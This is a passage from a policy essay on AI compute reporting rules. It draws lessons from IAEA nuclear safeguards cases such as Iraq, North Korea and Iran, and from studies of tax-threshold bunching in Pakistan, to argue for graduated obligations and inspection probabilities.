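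If a rule applies to any model sold in a market, wherever it was trained, moving the training doesn't help a company unless it also hides the run. The only lawful way to avoid the rule is to leave the market. Suppose Europe would account for €175 million of a model's €700 million in sales, and reporting the run would create a 20 percent chance of losing those European sales. Leaving Europe would cost the company €175 million, while reporting would cost it €35 million on average. Leaving would make sense only if the paperwork and other duties cost more than the €140 million difference.

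Fines can give a company with small European sales and a large business elsewhere a reason to stay out of Europe. The EU scales its maximum fine to worldwide turnover, so a company with €50 billion in turnover, €1 billion of it from Europe, could face a fine of €1.5 billion. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to stay out even if it intends to comply, because an honest mistake could cost more than a year's European sales. This seems a more realistic worry than a mass departure of data centres.

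A reporting duty alone did not cause a move in any of the documented cases. INF Tech and the other Chinese companies went abroad because they could not buy the chips at home. The savers in Johannesen and Zucman's study faced a tax bill if their accounts came to light, but most of them left their money where it was.

Moving the company abroad could even bring an American developer new restrictions. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report that names the parties, the destination, and the type and number of chips. An American developer can therefore build a cluster in Malaysia without a licence, as long as its supplier files these reports. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore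 to avoid reporting at home, the same chips would need a licence.

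## Correct and complete declarations: what nuclear safeguards show

A developer that trains abroad answers to a different government, so closing that gap would require governments to agree to report to each other or to a common body. Governments have reported on nuclear material this way for more than half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Most of these countries accepted its checks, called safeguards, when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

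As with compute, a report can lead to trouble. In Iran's case, foreign air forces bombed sites that it had declared.

### How a state declares its material

The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement on this model accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether the material is on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Uranium moved to a foreign plant that the state controls is still covered.

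The state first sends the agency a list of its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It divides its nuclear sites into zones called material balance areas, measures what enters and leaves each zone, and reports any change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs. The plant's operator also periodically measures the material present in each zone.

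Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If the operator finds only 518 kg, the other 2 kg is "material unaccounted for", which could be a measuring error, residue in a pipe or theft. The agency states how much is unaccounted for in each zone and how accurate that figure is.

To judge whether a missing amount matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A large plant's measuring errors can exceed this. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the total could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses seals and surveillance to detect anyone removing material.

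On routine inspections, inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records and take their own measurements, but only at agreed points. While checking the state's first declaration, they can also go anywhere that the declaration or a related inspection indicates there is nuclear material. If the agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection elsewhere. This requires the state's consent, although in an urgent case the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay.

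A state can ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment. Below 20 percent, it counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The limit is therefore 125 kg of uranium at 4 percent, 5 kg at 20 percent, or 1.1 kg at 90 percent. The two formulas give the same result at 20 percent, so a state gains nothing by keeping its uranium just below that level.

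This exemption would be hard to exploit by dividing material among, say, ten laboratories, because the limit applies to the total exempted in the state. The state also has to ask for the exemption, so the agency learns about the material anyway, whereas a developer below a compute threshold tells the regulator nothing.

States with very little nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. The original version gave the agency little ability to check whether a state still qualified, and the agency tightened the terms in 2005. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, the agency's General Conference was still appealing in 2022 to states with the old version.

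If the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its material out of weapons, the Board may report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board does not have to show that anyone diverted material, but the state must have every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto them.

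The agency cannot refuse what a state declares. Safeguards set no limit on enrichment, so a state can enrich uranium to 60 percent and stay within its agreement as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors see it. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*, by contrast, an honest filing could lead to a refusal. The nuclear system is designed so that states lose little by declaring honestly, but honest declarations are still hard to get.

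### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if nothing is missing. A developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 1.7 × 10^25 has filed an incorrect declaration. A developer that reports one run accurately but omits another has filed an incomplete one, and checking the reported run more carefully would not reveal the omission.

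When governments negotiated the model agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that the state had reported. For the next twenty years, however, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites. Iraq took advantage of this by letting inspectors visit its declared facilities while it built a weapons programme elsewhere, including in undeclared buildings near those facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, annual inspections had detected virtually none of it. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Hirsch (2004), in *The Nonproliferation Review*, writes that it was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

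Iraq behaved like the Danish taxpayers who declared their salaries honestly and hid income that no employer had reported. Reporting honestly on its declared sites did Iraq little harm and made it look cooperative. Its chance of being caught at undeclared sites was close to zero because inspectors did not go there.

Between 1991 and 1993, the Board confirmed that existing agreements already allowed the agency to check whether declarations were complete. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gives the agency more information and wider access. Signing one is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service counted 129 in force in 2017.

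Under the protocol, a state also declares things that could help it make nuclear material, such as research that uses no nuclear material and trade in nuclear equipment. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a State Department analysis, argues that this makes the early stages of a secret programme much harder to hide, because the agency can compare the declaration with information from other states. If a supplier abroad reports selling centrifuge parts, the buyer's declaration should mention them. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places and take surface samples.

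A compute regulator could do the same by asking developers to declare chip purchases, power contracts and data centre leases as well as training runs. A developer that wanted to hide a run would then also have to hide its preparations, and its suppliers would have records of them.

### North Korea, South Africa and South Korea

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. Part of the plutonium slowly decays into americium after separation, so analysts can estimate when it was separated. The International Atomic Energy Agency's samples indicated several campaigns, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

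The agency asked to see two undeclared sites that might hold waste from this work. In February 1993, the Board called access to them "essential and urgent". North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. The following year, the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

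The checks worked because inspectors could compare North Korea's false declaration with their samples. But North Korea suffered less from being exposed than it might have expected, and by refusing inspections it got an offer that honest states did not receive. Developers that report their compute will notice if a regulator negotiates with one it has caught and gives it better terms than theirs.

South Africa had almost the opposite incentives. It built a few nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, when its white-minority government was negotiating an end to its rule and wanted better relations abroad. It admitted the weapons programme only in 1993, when it had no weapons left to lose and so risked little by reporting. The agency still had to reconstruct years of uranium production from plant records to judge whether the declaration was complete, and South Africa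 helped by giving inspectors more access than its agreement required.

This is encouraging evidence of what an agency can check when the state cooperates, but it is weak evidence about states that still have something to hide. A developer might likewise be willing to describe a hidden run once the model was obsolete.

South Korea disclosed in 2004, after its Additional Protocol took effect, that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated some plutonium in the 1980s. Inspectors had started asking about some of the work, so the disclosure was not entirely voluntary. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance and did not report the country to the Security Council. The amounts were small, South Korea cooperated, and it was an American ally.

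Romania's case is closer to a straightforward confession. In the early 1990s, its new government told the agency that the previous regime had secretly reprocessed a little plutonium in 1985. The Board reported this to the Security Council only "for information purposes". Confessing must have been easier for the new government because the previous regime was responsible.

Late disclosure of small past experiments therefore seems fairly safe for a state that then cooperates. But Romania and South Korea were confessing violations, so their cases are weaker evidence about declaring a large, lawful and valuable stockpile, which is closer to what a developer with a big cluster would have to do.

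### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

Iran had a large declared stockpile and a record of incomplete declarations. The IAEA had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, because Iran had failed to account for these traces (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

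Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on the day of that finding. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Most of the dates below come from the agency's November 2026 report, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Iran declares the Isfahan plant |
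| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three on 22 June; the agency stops its inspections and then withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
| Later in September 2025 | UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended return |
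| 20 November 2025 | The Board asks for regular reports on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo arrangement |
| 28 February 2026 | A second war begins, in which the United States and Israel attack nuclear sites again |
| June 2026 | The two sides sign a memorandum on ending the war; the Board tells Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |

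After the memorandum, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They have not resumed at the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but nowhere else. Bushehr is undamaged, so Iran has allowed inspection at a site where the inspectors' findings pose little risk to it.

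The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the June 2025 attacks. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the stock is still at one site but has not been able to check. It also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has concluded that it cannot rule out diversion, which is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything.

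The Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board had put off this step three times before. Russia and China voted against and could veto any new sanctions, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely. The Board's 2006 referral did lead to sanctions, which shows that the penalty depends heavily on relations among the Security Council's permanent members at the time.

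Iran could also leave the system. A senior member of parliament says a bill to leave the NPT could pass quickly if the state decided to do so, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

### Did declaring make Iran a target?

Iran says it opened its facilities to inspectors and its enemies bombed them. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry attributes the supposed non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had built sites underground because of the threat of attack.

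Western governments say Iran caused the crisis by hiding things. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran has called safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible, but the four governments cite Grossi's view that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

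The order of events counts against part of Iran's account. The attacks cannot have caused the Board's finding of June 2025, which came before the first bombs and concerned much older questions about undeclared sites. They did cause the later breakdown in inspections, at least in the sense that the agency had inspectors in Iran until the attacks.

Declaring the Isfahan plant probably did not expose it either. Israel could not have planned a 12-day bombing campaign overnight, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location. Western intelligence services knew about Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before Iran told the agency about them. Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but the Savage Minds newsletter *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, which repeats the accusation, gives no evidence for it.

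Iran's argument is stronger for the uranium it declared correctly. Inspectors measured the stockpile, and the agency regularly reported its size. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a firmly pro-Western editorial, calls transparency the best protection against attack. It also says the stockpile, together with Iran's refusal to account for it, was the reason for the air strikes. If so, an accurate count helped to make the case for bombing. Iran's declarations did not protect it, though Israel might have attacked on its own intelligence anyway, and hiding the stockpile might have alarmed Israel even more.

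Both accounts can be partly right because they explain different things. Incomplete declarations explain much of the suspicion about Iran before June 2025. Fear of another attack is a plausible reason to keep inspectors out now, though a state with something to hide could also use it as an excuse.

Other states will also draw conclusions from the fact that North Korea refused inspections, built weapons and has not suffered a comparable attack, while a state with a large declared stockpile and no weapons has now suffered two. The agency did not order either attack and could not have prevented them. The qL term in the earlier inequality therefore has to cover what anyone might do with the information, including governments that never signed the agreement. For a developer, that could be a foreign government that wants to sabotage its data centre or a domestic agency that wants its chips.

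### What a state gets for declaring

States that accept safeguards can buy nuclear technology more easily. The NPT requires its members to insist on safeguards when they supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency also gives technical help in sensitive fields only under safeguards. Parties to the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty may supply other non-nuclear-weapon states only if the recipients have comprehensive safeguards agreements, and parties to the Central Asian treaty also require an Additional Protocol.

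Declaring can also reassure a rival. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that checks nuclear material in both countries. Each side gave up some secrecy and gained a way to check that the other was not building a bomb. This works best when both rivals have something to declare. A developer that revealed its compute while its competitors stayed silent would get nothing comparable in return.

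These benefits reward states for joining the system, which is different from rewarding them for telling the truth. Iraq had the standing of a treaty member while it hid its programme. As the example in euros suggested, a benefit that every filer receives can persuade a company to file. But a company that files a false figure receives it too, so safeguards need measurements as well as rewards.

### How the agency protects what it learns

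The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. It must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not pass on what it learns to any other state or organisation. Within the agency, it may share details only with the Board and with staff who need them for their work. It may publish even summaries of a state's material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees.

Inspectors can also examine sensitive design documents on the state's premises, so the documents don't have to go to Vienna. The state can reject individual inspectors, although the agency can refer repeated refusals to the Board. If a plant uses a secret process, the state can ask the agency to measure only what enters and leaves that part of the plant. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers well, since a regulator could measure the chip-hours a cluster uses without seeing the model or its data.

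A separate procedure covers military uses that the treaty allows, such as naval reactors. A state can take material out of safeguards for such a use, and the agency learns the total quantity and composition but receives no classified details. A compute agreement would need a similar exemption for defence work. That exemption would also be an obvious place to hide a run, because the authority would know how much compute had gone into the military programme but very little about what it had produced.

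These rules bind the agency's staff but cannot stop member states from sharing what they learn. The Board's members receive the reports on Iran, and Reuters saw the confidential report of 13 November 2026 on the day the agency issued it. Tabnak later published its text. A company should therefore assume that anything it tells a body with 35 governments on its board may become public. Restrictions on how a government may use reported data are a separate issue, and they are most important when the government that receives the report can also punish the company.

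### Which parts carry over to compute

In 2024, BIS expected at most 15 companies to file reports, so a compute agency could spend much more time on each one than the IAEA can spend on most of its 190 states. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and both are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would put the fewest obligations on the countries where developers do the largest training runs.

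Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Uranium particles led inspectors to question Iran about sites it had never declared, and plutonium samples contradicted North Korea's account of its past nuclear work. Computation leaves heat, a power bill, and perhaps a trained model that the owner can copy or delete. Chips are easier to check than computation because inspectors can count them much as they count fuel rods, but a chip looks the same after it has been used to train a dangerous model.

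An inspector could still keep accounts of chip time. The operator of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If it logs 4 million for training, 2.5 million for answering users and 0.5 million for repairs and idle time, 0.2 million are unaccounted for. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips described earlier would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in those hours, well below the EU threshold.

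For larger clusters, this method has the same weakness as nuclear accounting at large plants. A cluster of 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 7 million of them, or 0.8 percent. An account accurate to within 1 percent could miss the whole run, even if the operator labelled every hour honestly.

Nuclear technology and AI computing both have civilian and military uses, but inspectors can use uranium's enrichment level to help judge which use its owner intends. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, so a stock at 60 percent needs an explanation. The exemption formula also uses enrichment to give more weight to more dangerous material. A FLOP count doesn't indicate intended use in this way, because two training runs of the same size on the same chips can produce a translation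 system and a cyberweapon.

Nuclear physics does not change. A significant quantity of uranium-235 has stayed at 25 kg for decades, and governments still use the model agreement that the Board approved in 1971. If better methods halved the uranium needed for a bomb every nine months, roughly as fast as better algorithms reduce the compute that language models need, that figure would fall below 4 kg in two years, and the agency would have to keep rewriting its exemptions and inspection schedules. A compute agreement would therefore need a quick way to change its thresholds, but states might hesitate to sign something whose reach could grow without their consent.

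Benefits may work better as an incentive for reporting compute than for reporting nuclear material. A country that receives a reactor keeps it for decades, but AI developers replace their chips every few years to stay competitive, so a supplier can make each new sale conditional on honest reports. This depends on buyers having few other suppliers. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia suggests that buyers will look for ways around the conditions.

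The largest difference between nuclear safeguards and domestic compute reporting is that safeguards apply to states, while compute reporting applies to companies. A government can search a company's offices, demand its records and prosecute its managers. The IAEA can do none of this to a state, which can suspend cooperation, as Iran did, or leave the treaty, as North Korea did. Domestic compute reporting should therefore be easier to enforce than nuclear safeguards, at least while the company stays within the government's jurisdiction. An international agreement would lose this advantage, because a government that wanted its own developers to win might help them under-report.

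Domestic regulators could still borrow the standard for referral. The Board can act when it is unable to verify that nothing has gone wrong, a much lower threshold than the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues propose. A rule that let a regulator order an inspection whenever it could not confirm a declared total would catch more false reports. It would also inconvenience honest companies with poor records, so a closer look should probably come before any fine.

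### What proposals for AI agreements borrow

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* borrows most directly from nuclear safeguards. It proposes an international agency that would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, backed by an agreement that would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The agency would mainly check governments, which would check companies. Nuclear safeguards divide the work in a similar way, with each state keeping its own accounting system and the IAEA verifying what that system reports.

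The chip agreement also copies the nuclear trade bargain and makes it tougher, because a country would lose access to a product it needs repeatedly. Countries that design and make the chips already have them, so the agreement offers them much less. They would need another reason to accept inspections, such as the reassurance about each other that Argentina and Brazil got. The agreement would also lose force as China and others learned to make competitive chips.

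Certification would test whether a country had adequate rules, much as the early inspections tested whether declared sites were in order. Iraq would have done well on such a test in 1990, despite its undeclared nuclear work. To find undeclared training runs, the agency would also need information from chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers, and a right to visit places that no government had listed.

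An AI agency would also need its own measurements. IAEA inspectors can weigh a container of uranium or send a sample to a laboratory. An AI agency could count chips and monitor data centres, but until chips can securely record the computation they perform, it would have to rely on the developer's report of how much compute a model had used.

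## Graduated obligations instead of a single line

An authority that has to rely on a developer's own compute figure can still reduce the developer's gain from misreporting it. The EU AI Act imposes few duties on a training run just below its compute threshold and the full set on a run just above it. Graduated obligations rise with compute, either in steps or smoothly, so a slightly larger run brings only slightly more work.

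### Notches and kinks

A notch is a threshold at which the total burden jumps, whereas at a kink the burden starts to grow without a jump. Income taxes normally have kinks because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. If it applied to all of a person's income, the threshold would be a notch, and a small pay rise could leave them with less money.

In a hypothetical example, a developer could bring its planned run under the threshold by cutting it by 10 percent, which would reduce the model's value by $10 million. If crossing the threshold costs $40 million at once, the developer cuts the run and is $30 million better off. If the cost instead rises smoothly from zero at the threshold to $4 million at the planned size, cutting the run would lose $10 million to save $4 million, so the developer keeps the planned size and reports the run.

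The number of developers that trim their runs depends on how quickly the loss grows with the size of the cut. A sensible developer has already chosen a size at which a little more compute would hardly pay for itself, so small cuts cost it little and large cuts cost a lot. Suppose a 5 percent cut loses $2.5 million, a 10 percent cut $10 million and a 20 percent cut $40 million. With the notch, every developer that can get under the threshold by cutting less than 20 percent will do so. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the regulator gets no reports of runs planned at 1 to 1.25 times that size. With the kink, the developer in the example still gains slightly by cutting 2 percent, which loses $0.4 million and saves $0.8 million, but its run stays above the threshold and it still reports.

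The notch also gives developers more incentive to lie about their compute or split it up. A developer that gets its counted total under the threshold by any means saves $40 million with the notch and $4 million with the kink. If hiding a run costs €5 million, as in the earlier example, it might not be worthwhile with the kink.

### What Pakistani taxpayers did

Pakistan's income tax once consisted almost entirely of notches. Each bracket had a single rate that applied to all of a person's income. The rate rose from 0 to 25 percent over 13 notches for self-employed people, and from 0 to 20 percent over 20 notches for wage earners.

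Suppose the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent at an income of 1,000,000 rupees (again, invented figures). Someone who earns exactly a million keeps 900,000 rupees, while someone who earns 1,020,000 keeps only 892,500. People above the notch keep less than 900,000 until their income reaches about 1,028,600. Anyone between those two incomes would have more money and more free time if they worked less and earned exactly a million.

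*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) uses the records of everyone who filed a personal tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into 100-rupee income bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number of people in each band, leaving out the bands near the notches. The curve estimates how many people would have reported each income without the notch. The notches were at round numbers, which many people report anyway, so they also allowed for the usual clustering at similar round numbers without a notch.

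Self-employed people clustered sharply just below every notch, and unusually few reported incomes just above it. Wage earners did the same on a smaller scale. The clustering was large even though taxpayers were not very sensitive to tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimate that a 10 percent increase in what self-employed people keep from each extra rupee would raise their reported income by only 1 to 3 percent. Crossing a notch costs so much in tax that even people who barely respond to ordinary tax changes will avoid it.

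Still, in the income ranges where earning less would have left taxpayers better off, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed did not move out. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without inattention and other obstacles, clustering would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. People who had filed before made this mistake less often. A later version of the study, in Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, adds data for 2009 and finds that the mistake slowly became less common. A large AI developer has lawyers who will read the threshold carefully, so its behaviour should be closer to what the theory predicts than that of these Pakistani taxpayers.

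In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one with kinks. For anyone who picked the cheaper option, the choice replaced each notch with two kinks at different incomes. Clustering at the old notches disappeared. Kleven and Waseem sometimes found a little clustering at the new kinks where the tax began to rise faster, but it was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging for graduated obligations, but the reform covered only wage earners, who have little room to adjust their incomes because employers report their pay. The data also cover only the first year, and some people may have needed longer to learn where the new kinks were.

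### Clustering on paper

If developers cluster below a compute threshold, they may be training smaller models, which might suit a regulator. But they may instead be training the same models and underreporting the compute, which leaves the regulator unaware of large models.

Kleven and Waseem compared the incomes that Pakistani wage earners declared with those their employers had reported. About two-thirds of the clustering reflected real changes in income, and the rest seems to have come from misreporting.

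Companies behaved differently under a Pakistani rule that taxed them on either their profits or their sales, whichever tax was higher. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues studied the rule in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, and Waseem, a co-author, gives the details in his thesis, using 24,290 annual company returns from 2006 to 2010. For most of those years, the main rates were 35 percent of profits and 0.5 percent of sales, so the two taxes were equal when profits were 1.43 percent of sales. Above that point, inventing 100 rupees of costs saved a company 35 rupees in tax, but below it, invented costs saved nothing because the company paid tax on its sales. The threshold was a kink because the tax bill didn't jump there.

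Companies clustered at the kink anyway. The excess was about 4.4 times the number of companies Waseem would have expected in a band 0.2 percentage points wide. The clustering vanished in 2008, when the government suspended the tax on sales, and moved to 2.86 percent in 2010, when the government doubled that tax. The kink hardly changes a company's incentive to produce more, so changes in production cannot explain much of the clustering. By Waseem's formula, they could explain all of it only if a 1 percent change in the reward for producing changed output by more than 100 percent. Companies probably clustered because they stopped inventing costs once doing so no longer saved them tax.

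A kink can cause a lot of clustering when companies only have to change a number on a form. Clustering was stronger among companies that were small, borrowed little or sold to the public, all of which leave fewer records with other businesses. For compute, the equivalent is a developer that owns its data centre.

### How often to check each tier

Changing the schedule doesn't remove the need for inspections, but it does affect how many a regulator needs. The several-level model by Kaplow and Shavell gives a rule for this. Each level of behaviour carries its own burden, and people choose which level to report. To keep everyone honest at the lowest cost, the authority should examine people who report a given level with this probability:

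examination probability = (highest burden − reported burden) ÷ (maximum sanction − reported burden)

Suppose three tiers carry burdens of 0, 10 and 40, and the authority can make any company lose at most 100 in total, including the burden it has already borne. The last column shows how much a company that belongs in the top tier would lose on average if it reported each tier.

| Reported tier | Burden | Examination probability | Average cost to a top-tier company |
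|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 40% | 0 + 40% of 100 = 40 |
| Middle | 10 | 33% | 10 + 33% of 90 = 40 |
| Top | 40 | 0% | 40 |

A top-tier company gains nothing by reporting a lower tier, so it may as well tell the truth. A middle-tier company that reported the low tier would pay 40 on average instead of 10. The authority doesn't examine companies that report the top tier, because no company has a reason to overstate its tier.

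The burden on the top tier determines how often the authority must examine companies in the lower tiers. If the top burden rose from 40 to 70, the examination probabilities would rise to 70 percent for the low tier and 67 percent for the middle, even though nothing else had changed for companies in those tiers. For this reason, the best schedule in Kaplow and Shavell's model keeps the top burden too low to fully deter the most harmful act.

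Adding a middle tier saves few inspections by itself. Suppose there are ten low-tier companies, six in the middle and four at the top. The three-tier schedule requires an average of six inspections. If the middle companies had no duties, like the low-tier ones, the average would rise to 6.4. If they had full duties, it would fall to four, because only the ten low-tier companies would need checking. A regulator therefore needs another reason to add a middle tier, such as getting more companies to report or sparing them duties out of proportion to the risk.

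The probabilities in the table hold only if, as in Kaplow and Shavell's simpler model, an examination always reveals the truth and companies care only about their average costs. The authority must also stick to the probabilities it has announced. This is difficult because if every company tells the truth, examinations find nothing, and a regulator short of staff will be tempted to stop doing them. If examinations missed 30 percent of false reports, the probabilities would have to rise to about 57 and 48 percent, and with a top burden of 70 the authority would have to examine every company that reported the low tier.

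The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model also knows whom it could examine. A compute regulator would have to consider examining every company that might have trained a large model and reported nothing. The rule cannot work if a refusal costs a start-up more than the maximum sanction, because the formula then gives an examination probability above 100 percent.

### A schedule for compute

This suggests keeping the burden of a compute report well below the maximum sanction and deciding refusals by some other means. Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion because compute is a weak measure of risk. They recommend attaching light, provisional duties to crude measures and burdensome, final ones to measures that track risk more closely. They also say that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

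A schedule along these lines might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Tier | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A run above 10^25 FLOP | A short report of the total, the chips used and the hours they ran, plus notice of serious incidents |
| Rising duties | A run above 10^26 FLOP | Outside testing and security checks that increase with the size of the run |
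| Permission | Test results that show a dangerous capability, or a run larger than any before it | The authority can delay, limit or refuse |

The middle tier can avoid creating a notch if its main duty grows smoothly with compute. Suppose a developer must complete ten days of outside testing for every doubling of compute above 10^26. A run of 2 × 10^26 would need 10 days, and a run of 10^27 would need about 33. A developer that reported a run of 1.3 × 10^26 as 0.95 × 10^26 would avoid about four days of testing. If a single threshold triggered every duty, the same false report would let the developer avoid them all.

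Some duties, such as incident reporting, are all-or-nothing. They belong in the lowest tier, where they are a small burden. A company in this tier also needs some assurance that the figures it reports won't lead to a restriction later, and the schedule of obligations alone cannot provide this.

A compute-based permission requirement is easiest to defend for a training run larger than any before it. Heim and Koessler consider models from such runs the most important to include, because their capabilities are the hardest to predict. The developer also has no comparable model to point to as evidence of safety. But a developer would also lose the most if refused permission for such a run, so the regulator could not rely on the developer's own report. It would need outside records, which are at least easier to get for the few companies with enough chips for a run that large.

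### How present laws compare

The American proposal of 2024 resembled the lowest of these tiers, *Certified Safe* starts at the highest, and the laws in force fall between them.

The EU's threshold is a notch, although the Act softens it by allowing exemptions. Heim and Koessler also suggested in 2024 that the Act's codes of practice could vary the required safety measures according to test results.

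The American state laws are less graduated than they look. A start-up takes on light duties when it crosses the compute threshold and heavier ones when its revenue passes $500 million. A company that already has $1 billion in revenue takes on both sets at once when it crosses the compute threshold, which makes the threshold a notch for that company. The few companies that can afford the largest runs are often in this position.

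Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. This would let the Commission concentrate on the most advanced models, but the obligations would still begin all at once, just at a higher threshold, and the Commission would no longer be notified of training runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It could instead raise the threshold only for the heavier duties and keep a short report at 10^25. The report would add little work, since providers already have to document their compute.

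### More lines, more numbers to argue about

The most obvious objection is that a schedule with several thresholds gives companies more of them to avoid. In the Pakistani data, most notches raised the average tax rate by only 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, yet self-employed people still clustered below every notch. Replacing one large notch with four smaller ones may reduce the gain from each lie, but it won't stop the lying. Each threshold also gives developers another reason to split a run, unless the law adds the parts together.

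A smooth schedule avoids these jumps but gives more developers a reason to understate their compute. Under the EU's single threshold, a developer that has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP gains little by reporting 5 × 10^25, because the same duties apply. If duties rise with each extra FLOP, every developer has a small reason to understate, including those far above the current threshold. Honest estimates vary too much for a regulator to prove most small understatements. A smooth schedule is therefore likely to produce more reports that are slightly wrong, while fewer companies stay out of the system. For a regulator that mainly needs to know who is training large models, this is probably an improvement.

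Developers may try to avoid even the first obligation. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, a study of South African tax records by Anagol, Davids and colleagues, finds that people and firms seem to treat the point where they first owe tax as a notch, although it is only a kink. Developers could react the same way to the first duty to report, perhaps because joining the system feels like a larger step than it is. Setting the first threshold so low that any serious developer is well above it would address this, because staying below it would mean giving up a large part of the model's value.

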